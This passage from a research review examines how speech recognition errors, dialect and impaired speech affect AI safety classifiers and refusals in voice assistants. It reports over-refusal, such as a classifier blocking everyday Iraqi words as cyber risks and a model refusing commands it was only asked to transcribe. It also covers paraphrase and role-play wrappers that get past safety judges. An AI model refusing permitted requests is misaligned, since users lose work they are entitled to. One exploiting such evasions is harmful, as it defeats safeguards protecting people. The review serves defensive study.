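Recordings of people reading from a script provide little evidence about how models respond to requests that people make up as they speak. Peng and colleagues had six people, a man and a woman from each of three demographic groups, read all 246 queries aloud. Averaged over the 12 models, 21.5% of the queries succeeded, compared with 22.1% for the synthetic voice in the same comparison. This is good evidence that a synthetic voice can replace a person reading aloud, but the readers and the synthesiser produced the same fluent sentences, which averaged only 12 words. The RedVox recordings have the same limitation because the participants also read prepared text.

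VoiceAgentBench is a partial exception. Its speech is also synthetic, and it includes no tests with background noise, but Whisper still made serious recognition errors in several Indian languages. The benchmark is probably the best existing material for studying misheard harmful requests, even though it contains no deliberate hesitations or restarts.

Recordings of spontaneous speech would add both disfluencies and recognition errors, in realistic combinations. Speakers restart sentences, run them together and pronounce words incompletely, and recognition errors tend to cluster where speakers break off, as Wepner and colleagues found in Austrian German. People also phrase requests differently when they talk. A written safety prompt often states its harmful aim in one clear command, while a speaker might begin with a story about a neighbour and get to the request in the third sentence. Researchers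 could collect such speech by describing a situation to participants and letting them make the request in their own words.

With these recordings, a tester could separate the effect of speaking from the effect of recognition errors. The same language model would receive three versions of each request: a fluent written version with the same meaning, a verbatim transcript made by a person, and the recogniser's output. If R is the refusal rate for each version, then

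R(written) − R(recogniser) = [R(written) − R(verbatim)] + [R(verbatim) − R(recogniser)]

The first bracket measures the effect of spoken phrasing, including fillers and restarts, and the second measures the effect of the recogniser's changes. The second could well be negative, because many recognisers delete fillers and so bring the text closer to a typed prompt. If a model refused 80% of the written requests, 74% of the verbatim transcripts and 76% of the recogniser's output, spoken phrasing would have lowered the refusal rate by 6 points and the recogniser would have raised it by 2. A test on the recogniser's output alone would show only the net drop of 4 points.

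Collecting harmful speech is harder than collecting harmful text. Only half of the 52 researchers who contributed to RedVox agreed to have their data released. In a survey afterwards, 61.5% of respondents were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content, and 56.4% felt more responsible for harmful words they spoke than for those they wrote. Improvising a harmful request might well feel worse than reading one aloud.

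For cascades, however, researchers would not have to publish the voices. The language model receives only text, so a team could run the recordings through several recognisers, remove personal details and release the transcripts alone. Participants in the RedVox survey were much more comfortable with releasing harmful text. The drawback is that nobody else could run the recordings through newer recognisers, so the transcripts would become outdated as recognisers improve.

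## Toxicity classifiers on machine and corrected transcripts

When a moderation classifier screens a cascade's transcript, one recognition error can mislead both the classifier and the language model. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes such a system, in which one component transcribes the audio and a text classifier scores the transcript for risky content. This check adds little time because a cascade has to run the recogniser anyway. According to *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), a text moderator adds 50–100 milliseconds to the 180–220 milliseconds that a small version of Whisper takes to transcribe.

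To know whether a better recogniser would help, a developer has to find out how many of the classifier's mistakes come from bad transcripts.

### The same clips with two sets of transcripts

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compared how toxicity classifiers, now several years old, performed on machine and corrected transcripts. The study used 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, a collection of speech drawn mostly from the web. Each clip lasts two to eight seconds and comes with a Whisper transcript.

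Three annotators per language decided whether each clip was toxic, meaning it contained profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, or threats or bullying. They also noted whether the clip mentioned a social group, such as women or Muslims. They saw the transcript only after answering these questions, so its mistakes could not influence the labels. They then corrected the 21% of transcripts that did not match the audio.

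The team compared four classifiers:

| Classifier | Method | Input |
|---|---|---|
| ETOX | list of toxic words | transcript |
| Detoxify | neural network trained on written comments | transcript |
| MuTox, transcript only | neural network trained on speech and text | transcript |
| MuTox | the same training | transcript and audio |

They reran the first three on the corrected transcripts. Precision here is the share of flagged clips that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic clips that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it flags. Correction raised the F1 scores slightly and barely changed the false positive rate on clips that mention a social group. (The team published both results as bar charts without figures.)

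Both runs used the same audio, labels and classifiers, so false alarms that disappeared when the transcripts were corrected came from recognition errors, and those that remained came from the classifiers misjudging accurate transcripts. One Spanish clip, which the annotators labelled harmless, translates as "He was a very bad person, killed many Jews". A classifier that associates mentions of Jews with abuse may flag this sentence even if the transcript is accurate. Most of the false alarms on group mentions seem to have come from the classifiers, so Bell and colleagues recommend improving them before the transcripts.

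Some of the remaining mistakes may occur because even a perfect transcript leaves out tone of voice. The two versions of MuTox give some idea of how much this matters. The version with audio had a lower false positive rate and, unlike the transcript-only version, produced fewer false alarms when a clip mentioned a group. But it also had the lowest F1 score of the four classifiers. Its precision was higher than that of the transcript-only version, so its recall must have been lower, and part of the improvement may come from flagging fewer clips. Detoxify, which received no audio, also had a low false positive rate.

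The small effect of correction is weak evidence that recognition errors are harmless, because only about 410 of the roughly 1,900 transcripts changed. If correction fixed the verdict on one in ten of those 410, that would be a substantial gain where the recogniser had made a mistake, but it would affect only 2% of all clips. A score for the corrected clips alone would show how much recognition errors matter when they occur. The number of verdicts that flipped in each direction would also help, because new false alarms can cancel out the ones that correction removes.

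The labels are also somewhat noisy, since all three annotators agreed about toxicity on only 66% of clips after the first round. Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests. They expect transcription to matter more in languages that speech recognisers handle less well than English and Spanish.

Toxic speech is also different from a harmful request. "How do i pick the lock on my neighbours door" contains nothing offensive, so a toxicity classifier could reasonably let it through. The experiment is better evidence about false alarms on harmless speech than about dangerous requests that a screen would miss.

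### Recognition errors on unsafe speech

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) studied a wider range of harms in 24,000 synthetic English conversations. They started with 100 harmless conversations of three to ten turns. GPT-4o made each unsafe version by rewriting a single turn, in one of eight categories of harm and at one of five levels of severity, and a speech synthesiser read out the new turn. Five human raters who checked a sample recognised 97% of the unsafe conversations but also marked 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

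Whisper Large had a word error rate of 1.45% on the harmless turns and 1.95% on the unsafe ones. For the much smaller Whisper Base, the rates were 3.01% and 5.27%. The table gives the rates for unsafe turns by category.

| Category | Whisper Large (%) | Whisper Base (%) | Base relative to Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| General unsafe content | 3.05 | 7.58 | 2.5 times |
| Self-harm | 2.83 | 7.25 | 2.6 times |
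| Dangerous activities | 1.80 | 4.82 | 2.7 times |
| Deception | 1.80 | 5.13 | 2.9 times |
| Violence | 1.55 | 4.13 | 2.7 times |
| Hate | 1.53 | 4.06 | 2.7 times |
| Sexual content | 1.53 | 4.81 | 3.1 times |
| Harassment | 1.51 | 4.42 | 2.9 times |

Both recognisers made nearly twice as many errors on self-harm as on violence or hate. Severity made no consistent difference.

Ivry and Watanabe think that the wording of self-harm and general unsafe content is itself harder to recognise, and that real speech would show the same pattern. They resynthesised harmless turns and found that the synthetic voice added less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. But they did not check the unsafe turns, many of which the synthesiser spoke with emotions such as anxiety and may have pronounced less clearly. The gap between categories exists in this dataset, but recordings of people are needed to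 confirm that it exists elsewhere.

All of these rates are low. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* gives 8–12% as typical for noisy speech, and the synthetic speech has no hesitations, interruptions or background noise.

### Judges that read and judges that listen

The same team asked language models to judge the safety of each conversation on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Let s₀ be a judge's mean score for the harmless conversations and sᵢ its mean score for unsafe ones of severity i. Then

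sensitivity = the smallest of (s₀ − sᵢ) for i = 1, …, 5

A sensitivity of 0.4 means the judge lowers its score by at least 0.4 on average, even at the severity it detects least well. A negative value means that at some severity the judge rates unsafe conversations as safer than harmless ones.

The table compares each judge's results on the true text and on Whisper's transcripts. It also includes results from audio alone for models that accept audio. Llama's figures come from the full evaluation and the other three models' figures come from an additional one, so the rows are not directly comparable.

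| Judge | True text | Whisper Large | Whisper Base | Audio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.457 | 0.282 | 0.288 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.015 | −0.009 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.089 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.127 | 0.226 | 0.213 | −0.158 |

Llama lost 38% of its sensitivity on Whisper Large transcripts, although only about one word in fifty was wrong. A loss this large could matter a great deal to a screen with a fixed threshold. If harmless conversations scored 0.85 on average and the screen blocked everything below 0.5, the average unsafe conversation at the weakest severity would score 0.39 from the true text and be blocked, but would score 0.57 from the transcript and get through.

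Ivry and Watanabe suggest that few words in a conversation reveal the harm, so a handful of errors can hide it. This probably explains only part of the loss. Suppose an unsafe turn has 20 words and each has a 1.95% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About two thirds of such turns (0.9805²⁰ ≈ 0.67) would contain no errors. Even if every error in the remaining third completely hid the harm, sensitivity would fall by about a third, which is less than the loss the team measured. Longer turns would be more likely to contain errors, but most errors would presumably affect words that don't reveal the harm.

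Two other results also count against lost words as the main explanation. Whisper Base made 2.7 times as many errors on unsafe turns as Whisper Large, yet Llama did no worse with Whisper Base's transcripts. MiniCPM went from rating unsafe conversations as safer than harmless ones to detecting them fairly well, but only with Whisper's transcripts. A recogniser can't add evidence of harm that was missing from the true text, so some other difference must have shifted the scores, perhaps punctuation or the way the transcripts separated the turns. The choice of prompt probably didn't cause Llama's drop in performance, because the team selected the most sensitive of five prompts separately for each kind of transcript.

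If the form of a transcript can shift a judge's scores this much, a developer can't choose a recogniser by its error rate alone. The developer also has to test the classifier on transcripts from the recogniser it will work with, and may need to adjust the classifier's threshold when the recogniser changes.

Audio did not consistently improve the judges. Gemini was at least as sensitive with audio as with the true text, but it lost most of its sensitivity with Whisper's transcripts. In the full evaluation, Audio Flamingo 3 was much less sensitive with audio (0.154) than with the true text (about 0.28), while MERaLiON-2 was most sensitive with audio alone (0.229). Llama was more sensitive with Whisper's imperfect transcripts than either of those models was with audio. The additional evaluation gave some of the same models much lower scores, such as −0.015 instead of 0.229 for Qwen2-Audio on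 the true text, so the exact values are uncertain.

Audio helped more with ranking the severity of harm. The five severity levels form ten pairs, and a judge's score was the share of pairs it ranked correctly. With both audio and text, the judges ranked about 71% of pairs correctly for hate and 76% for deception, compared with 54% and 61% from transcripts alone. Hate and deception may depend more than other harms on how somebody says something.

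### Why an average can hide the important errors

A few wrong words in a medical transcript can greatly change its meaning. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests software that writes up doctors' consultations, includes a patient who can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless. The noisy transcript has "three or four steps" instead. These three word errors would add only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate of a 1,000-word consultation, but they make a mild limitation look serious.

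*WER is Unaware* (2025) grades transcription errors by their clinical impact on a three-level scale. Writing "ah" for a patient's "um" gets the lowest grade. The automatic grader loses points for exaggerating a cosmetic error, and slightly more for dismissing a significant one. A safety test could use a similar scale, with the most serious grade for errors that hide the speaker's intent.

An invented example shows how much the location of the errors can matter. Suppose people speak 1,000 unsafe requests of 20 words each, and one key word in each request reveals most of the harm. The classifier catches 90% of the requests when the key word is intact and 30% when it is lost. The language model refuses 80% when the key word is intact and 30% when it is lost. In either case, the two safeguards fail independently of each other.

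The recogniser gets 400 of the 20,000 words wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the errors are spread evenly, it gets 20 of the 1,000 key words wrong. But recognisers often do worse on names and rare words, as Deepgram's did in the dictation tests. If this one gets 10% of the key words wrong, that is 100 key words, and the other 300 errors are harmless.

| Invented example | Clean text | Errors spread evenly | More errors on key words |
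|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Key words lost | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Requests the classifier catches | 900 | 888 | 840 |
| Requests that pass the classifier and get an answer | 20 | 29 | 67 |

The last two columns have the same word error rate, but the classifier misses 112 requests in one and 160 in the other. The difference is greater when we count the requests that get past both safeguards. In the second case, 67 of 1,000 requests do, rather than the 40 we would get by multiplying the classifier's 16% miss rate by the 25% of requests the model answers, because the same lost words cause both safeguards to fail.

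Not all 67 answers would be dangerous. Of the 100 requests that lost their key word, 49 would pass both checks, and some of these would no longer be harmful without the word.

### Classifier verdicts on reworded text

Recognition errors usually leave most of a sentence intact, but dictation tools that condense or polish speech can reword all of it. Tests with paraphrases give some idea of how classifiers might respond to the reworded text.

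Researchers reworded online comments and ran them through four commercial classifiers: Perspective and those from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai. Translating the comments into another language and back left most verdicts unchanged, but paraphrasing them with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed many more. After paraphrasing, a pre-2025 version of OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally labelled unsafe. Perspective and Clarifai also changed most of their unsafe verdicts to safe. For Google's classifier, paraphrasing had similar effects in both directions, from unsafe to safe and from safe to unsafe.

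Some of these changes were correct, because a paraphrase can remove the offence. The researchers read paraphrases of 100 harmful Reddit comments and found that 16 were harmless. If the same share applies to the comments that OpenAI's classifier had flagged, correct changes account for about a quarter of the 65% that lost their unsafe label.

Open classifiers can also change their verdict when a text is reworded. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot replies and scored them with six models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Among replies that a model had confidently rated unsafe, 36–75% were rated safe in at least one paraphrase. Among replies confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% were rated unsafe in any paraphrase. The high percentages probably rest on few replies, since several are round numbers such as 50 and 75. Some of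 the changed verdicts may also be corrected mistakes. One model rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" unsafe, even though the sentence is a refusal.

These tests scored replies, not the requests that a screen in front of a cascade would check. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, 2025) also tested replies and found that a change of style alone could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points.

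Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to score all paraphrases of a reply similarly. Using the average score as the target made the models more consistent but less accurate, because their scores drifted towards "safe". A more cautious target avoided this. It cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian, and made both about two points more accurate on a separate benchmark.

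The training carried over only partly to styles the models had not seen, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, the two models changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts but more of their confident "safe" ones. For Granite Guardian, the share of replies it had confidently judged safe but changed to "unsafe" after at least one of these rewrites rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

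## Harmless requests refused because of dialect or impaired speech

Unfamiliar wording can also make a safeguard stricter. In SORRY-Bench, imitation dialect made some models more willing to help with unsafe requests, but the benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it could not show whether dialect also causes needless refusals. If unfamiliar input does make an assistant refuse more often, people who speak a dialect or have a speech impairment risk having harmless requests refused whenever they talk to it.

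Two studies from 2026 report refusals of this kind. Neither gave a language model a recogniser's transcript, and the causes appear to be different.

### Everyday Iraqi words blocked as cyber risks

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic and on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabic speakers share in writing. Native speakers wrote the questions, including 50 multiple-choice questions on understanding Iraqi and 20 on understanding standard Arabic. Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of the 50 Iraqi questions and one Iraqi item from another part of the test. All seven were about the meaning of everyday expressions, including *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). Fable 5 refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems, including four other Claude models, refused nothing in either variety.

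The refusals first appeared as blank replies, which can also occur when a model reaches its output limit or when the gateway that relays requests to many companies' models loses the reply. Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore raised the output limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and repeated the test in three separate runs. They also sent the items directly to Anthropic's interface. The same seven items failed every time. Both routes returned an official refusal with the category "cyber" and no generated text, which rules out a routing fault.

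The study does not show which part of Anthropic's system refused. Alseelawi and Aljumaily attribute the refusals to safety alignment, but Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, attributes this kind of response to safety classifiers. When a classifier declines a request before Fable 5 has written anything, the developer receives an empty reply, a count of zero output tokens and a category such as "cyber". A model that refuses on its own normally writes a sentence or two saying so. A classifier is therefore the more likely source, and the language model might well have answered. It was right on nearly all the Iraqi comprehension items that it did answer.

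Six refusals in 50 is 12%, but the sample is small. Alseelawi and Aljumaily use the Wilson interval, which suits small samples and rates near zero. For a rate p among n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 50, this gives about 6% to 24%.

The contrast with standard Arabic is weaker than it looks. If six refusals were spread at random among the 70 comprehension questions, all six would be on Iraqi questions about 12% of the time. The Iraqi and standard Arabic questions also differ in more than dialect, so a better control would repeat each refused question with the Iraqi word replaced by its standard equivalent. The contrast with the other systems is stronger because they all answered the same 50 Iraqi questions.

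One possible reason a filter for cyberattacks would stop a question about the word for "tea house" is the filter's safety margin. Anthropic says that a request must look very clearly safe to avoid triggering Fable 5's cyber classifier, and that it made this margin wider than for earlier models. As an invented example, suppose a classifier rates the risk of a vocabulary question at 0.02 in standard Arabic but at 0.15 in Iraqi, because it has seen little Iraqi. A threshold of 0.5 would let both through, while a threshold of 0.1 would block the Iraqi one. This explanation would fit the fact that only Fable 5 refused.

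Developers can also narrow such a margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. That classifier is separate from the cyber classifier, and Anthropic does not mention dialect among the changes.

A blocked user may still get an answer, because developers can name other Claude models to take over when Fable 5's classifier declines a request. The other Claude models in *Mizan* answered all seven items. But the user has to wait for both attempts, and the reply comes from a different, often less capable model. When replies are not streamed, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so one Iraqi word could affect the whole conversation.

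*Mizan* used typed questions with consistent spelling. Iraqi Arabic has no standard spelling, so different recognisers could spell the same word differently, and a filter might not treat those spellings alike. A recogniser trained mostly on standard Arabic might also replace an Iraqi word with a similar-sounding standard one, such as *hwaya* ("many") with *hiwaya* ("hobby"). Such an error might get the request past the filter, but the model would then answer the wrong question.

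### Commands that a model was only meant to transcribe

Dysarthria is impaired speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, for example in people with Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel et al., 2026) tests whether audio-language models recognise more words in such speech when given clinical information about the speaker. The models transcribed 11,218 recordings. One prompt only asked for a transcription, while others added the speaker's diagnosis, or the diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of features such as imprecise consonants.

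With the plain prompt, Gemma 4 12B refused 2.4% of the requests. With a clinical description, it refused about 24% of the requests, including 52% of the recordings of short commands to a digital assistant. It treated the words it was supposed to transcribe as instructions to follow and gave replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request".

The added description caused these refusals, since the model received the same recordings under both prompts. Transcript noise can't explain them because the model received no transcripts. The study has no recordings of unimpaired speakers, so it can't show whether dysarthria contributed to the original 2.4%.

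Some of the refusals may have little to do with safety. A model might decline "turn off the lamp" because it isn't connected to a lamp, and the refusal rate does not separate such refusals from those made because the command seemed harmful.

It is unclear whether the medical content of the description mattered. Moure and colleagues tested this on two other models, Voxtral Small and a small Gemma 4. Voxtral's word error rate was 13.9% with the plain prompt, 18.9% with the correct description, and 19.0% with another speaker's description. Unrelated text of the same length gave 17.0%, and extra transcription instructions of the same length gave 15.3%. Most of the increase in errors therefore came from having irrelevant text in the prompt. But these figures measure transcription errors rather than refusals, and the team did not run the same controls on Gemma 4 12B.

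Two other observations suggest that Gemma 4 12B failed to distinguish its instructions from other text. In exploratory runs, the description harmed transcription much less when it was in the developer's instructions instead of the user's message. And when the model reasoned before answering, its refusal rate with a description fell below 2%. But with the full description, the word error rate was about 50% with or without reasoning, so counting only refusals would have missed the transcription errors.

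The same confusion could occur in a cascade that uses a language model to correct transcripts. Told to correct "delete all my messages", the model might refuse to delete anything when it only had to return the sentence. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test, starting with short commands.

### How harmless wording becomes tied to refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, propose a more general explanation of over-refusal. A harmful training prompt also contains harmless material. Their example is a question about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate filing cabinets, offices and fetching documents with refusing. The team calls this harmless material a refusal trigger.

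To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet prompt became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three ways, each further from the original. The first rewrite changed the wording but kept every object, event and action. The second could drop one of them, and the third could drop any number. In the third rewrite, the filing-cabinet example was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office environment.

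The team then trained two models to refuse the harmful prompts and to answer ordinary harmless ones, minimising

L = α × (loss on refusing harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless prompts)

A higher α puts more weight on refusing. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused before and after training with α = 0.2. The Llama 3 model was a version already modified to remove its refusals.

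| Harmless prompt | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail may go | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Any details may go | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals fell as the prompts moved away from the trigger, but rewording alone made almost no difference. The models seem to have learned to refuse based more on the objects and actions in a prompt than on its exact wording. Part of the decline for Llama 2 was not due to training, since before training it refused the original triggers more often than the most distant versions. Training raised its refusal rate by 45 to 50 points at the first three distances and by 29 at the last.

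A second experiment gives better evidence that the triggers cause refusals. The team trained the Llama 3 model on 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, each with a helpful answer, instead of about 22,000 general harmless examples. Refusals of ordinary requests from the Koala collection dropped from 57.2% to 21.1%, and refusals of school arithmetic problems dropped from 95.8% to 1.0%. When the team used the rewrites least similar to the triggers, the model refused 60.3% of the Koala requests, so the examples had to resemble the triggers to help. With the trigger-based examples, however, the share of unsafe SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

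A model that refuses nearly all school arithmetic is far more cautious than any assistant on the market, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism but exaggerate its size. The team also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude measure.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes some refusals of harmless prompts to the refusals in the training data, so triggers are probably not the only cause. Models answered more prompts that were harmless but sounded alarming when the training refusals were phrased in 15 different ways, and still more when the training data left out the refusal sentence and kept only the reasons.

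The trigger account does not explain the Iraqi refusals very well. *Khosh* probably did not appear often in requests for malware. A model that learned its triggers in English should also refuse less in an unfamiliar language, as GPT-5.2 did in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where it refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

The account could still apply if Iraqi Arabic appeared mostly in attacks in the cyber classifier's training data, for example because testers wrote jailbreaks in dialect while the harmless examples came from standard text. Nothing published shows that this happened. Testing harmless questions in several rare dialects would help distinguish the explanations. The classifier should block questions in many of those dialects if unfamiliarity is the cause, but mainly in the dialects attackers have used if dialect has become a trigger.

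### Misheard words that resemble a trigger

None of these studies tested misheard words, so the following is inference. Fillers and missing punctuation don't change the objects and actions in a request, so the rewording result suggests that they should affect over-refusal very little, at least where triggers cause it.

A recognition error can introduce an object or action the speaker never mentioned, as when Whisper transcribed "aircraft hummin" as "aircraft handguns". An error can also remove a word that would have triggered a needless refusal.

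*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio-language models on speech that sounds harmful on its own but is harmless given the background noise, such as the sounds of an emergency. The models refused 17.8% to 66.2% of these recordings. A cascade would normally pass on the words without the background, so its language model would have even less basis for answering. However, a single alarming word should usually have less effect than the whole alarming sentences in these recordings.

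Misheard words probably have a small effect when averaged over all users, but the effect would be larger for some users than for others. In the dysarthria recordings, Whisper's word error rate was 5.1% for speakers whom clinicians rated near normal and 36.2% for those rated about 3 on a seven-point severity scale. In a 12-word request, that is about 0.6 errors for the first group and 4.3 for the second.

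Suppose, as rough assumptions, that one error in 100 produces a trigger and that a trigger raises the chance of refusal by 26 percentage points, the gap between the nearest and most distant prompts for Llama 3. The rate of needless refusals would then rise by about 0.16 percentage points for the first group and 1.1 for the second, seven times as much.

Repeating the request may not help. Fable 5 refused the same Iraqi items in every run, and a recogniser that gets a word wrong because of a speaker's pronunciation will probably get it wrong again. Most people can type the request instead, but many people with dysarthria also have trouble using their hands, so they would have to guess which word caused the refusal and find another way to say it.

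## Training on misrecognised and misspelt input: AudioGuard and Jais 3

Training safeguards on text that contains recognition errors may prevent some of these failures. The clearest test so far involves the moderation classifier in *AudioGuard*. The evidence for language models is less direct. Researchers have trained them to respond the same way to plain and disguised prompts, and the developers of Jais 3, a family of Arabic language models, trained theirs on misspelt questions, but neither group used transcripts of harmful requests.

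### How AudioGuard's classifier learns from recognition errors

AudioGuard checks a recording with two components. One detects sounds such as gunfire and features of the voice, such as whether the speaker is a child. The other is the transcript check mentioned earlier, which pairs Whisper large v3 with a classifier that the team built by adding a small output layer to Google's language model Gemma 3. The classifier labels each transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm, such as fraud, drugs or self-harm.

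The team converted labelled written texts to synthetic speech and back to text, which introduced misheard words and removed some punctuation. The classifier then learned to predict the original label from the imperfect transcript. For example, "how do i pick the lock on my neighbours door" might be labelled "criminal" and come back with "log" in place of "lock". The transcript keeps the original label, so nobody has to label it by hand.

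The label describes what the speaker asked for, which may differ from what the transcript says. Let t be a transcript, y the label of the original text, and q(y | t) the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Training minimises the average of

−log q(y | t)

This average is lowest when q(y | t) equals the share of training cases with transcript t whose original text has label y. If 95 of every 100 transcripts about picking "the log on my neighbours door" came from questions about locks, the ideal classifier would rate such a transcript 95% likely to be criminal, even though it contains no harmful request.

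That is arguably the right target for a screen, since it concerns what the speaker wanted. It should also reduce false alarms. If "aircraft hummin" was misrecognised as "aircraft handguns" and kept its "safe" label, the classifier would learn to give less weight to a single alarming word. But its probabilities depend on the mix of training texts, so a classifier trained on far more harmful texts than it meets in use will tend to flag too many texts.

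### About a third fewer errors

To measure the effect of the round trip, the team also trained the classifier without it. The table shows how often each version judged content correctly on the benchmark's speech set and on a second set of adversarial cases involving generated voices.

| | Speech set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the round trip | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy with the round trip | 93.6% | 95.9% |
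| Errors per 1,000 clips | 98 → 64 | 68 → 41 |
| Errors avoided | 35% | 40% |

The team ran no significance test, but the gain is probably real. If the two versions' results are treated as independent samples, differences this large would be unlikely to occur by chance with about 500 or more clips in each set, and the benchmark has 8,550 English items for testing content.

This gain may be larger than the gain on ordinary requests, however. The team kept an unsafe item in the benchmark only if standard text moderation had failed to flag its transcript, which puts such moderation at a disadvantage in any comparison on the benchmark. The comparison in the table is fairer, because both versions of the classifier faced the same items. But the harm in those items is easy to miss in a transcript, and training on recognition errors may help most with such requests.

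Gemini 3, which judged the audio directly and had no special training for these labels, was 93.4% accurate on the speech set. The round trip therefore made a small specialised classifier about as accurate as a large general model. On the second set, the classifier was more accurate, at 95.9% against Gemini 3's 90.2%.

Accuracy alone does not show whether the classifier missed fewer unsafe requests or raised fewer false alarms. Half of the English items are unsafe, and the other half are harmless but sound alarming. If the speech set has the same balance, avoiding 34 errors per 1,000 clips could mean that the miss rate fell by about 7 percentage points and the false alarm rate did not change, or that the false alarm rate fell by that much and the miss rate did not change.

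The team used the round trip in both training and evaluation, so the classifier was tested on much the same kinds of error it was trained on. This is realistic for a developer who will use the same recogniser, but another recogniser makes different mistakes. Synthetic speech also has few natural disfluencies, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier handles restarts and run-on sentences.

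When the team mixed background noise into the speech set, accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 79.3%. But that score required AudioGuard to be right about both the voice and the content, so the drop could have come from either. The combined scores also contain at least one mistake. On the second set, AudioGuard's reported accuracy is 89.0% for voice and content together but only 79.0% for voice alone, which is impossible.

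Even a reliable gain for a classifier would not show that a language model's refusals can improve in the same way, because a language model has to work out the request and write a suitable reply rather than only choose a label. In the HIVE experiments, retraining Llama on altered questions hardly helped it with casual speech.

### Training a model to answer both versions alike

Consistency training is a more direct way to carry refusals over from one form of a request to another. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to harmful requests wrapped in a role-play or other misleading text. They gave the model the plain request, saved its reply, and trained it to give the same reply to the wrapped version. With transcripts, the model would be trained to give the recogniser's version of a request the same reply it gave to the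 written one.

The team also tried to match the model's internal activations instead of its replies. If h(p) stands for the activations on prompt p, this method minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the words at the end of the prompt that both versions share. That suits a jailbreak placed in front of an unchanged request. In a transcript the changes can occur anywhere, and one misheard word near the end would leave very little to match. Training on replies has no such restriction.

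The table covers two of the five models the team trained. The first column shows the percentage of jailbroken ClearHarm requests that the model fulfilled. The other two show how many harmless but alarming prompts it answered.

| Model and training | Harmful, fulfilled | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Same replies | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
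| Same activations | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Same replies | 11.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Same activations | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Training on replies nearly eliminated harmful answers from Gemini, but Gemini also stopped answering a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The drop on XSTest is less certain because it is only ten of 86 prompts. Matching activations caused less over-refusal, but most of the jailbreaks still worked.

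The choice of training examples probably explains much of the over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and fulfilled when wrapped, so every saved reply was a refusal. They expect that adding harmless prompts would solve the problem, but did not test this. For transcript training, a developer could create harmless examples with the same procedure, pairing "how do i change the lock on my front door" with its transcript and training the model to give the same helpful answer to both.

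Developers would have to remove two kinds of pair before consistency training. The first is pairs in which the model already complies with the harmful written request, because training would teach it to comply with the transcript too. The second is pairs in which the recogniser has changed the meaning, because the saved reply does not answer the question in the transcript. For example, if "lock" were transcribed as "log", a model that learned to refuse "how do i pick the log" would also refuse people who had asked about firewood.

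Saved replies also have a weakness of their own. Because the model only copies them, it may learn the look of the training prompts instead of the general rule. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, avoided this by letting the model write its own reply to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the model, which received the clean prompt, then scored each token of that reply. For token yₜ, the difference is

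δₜ = log π(yₜ | altered prompt, reply so far) − log π₀(yₜ | clean prompt, reply so far)

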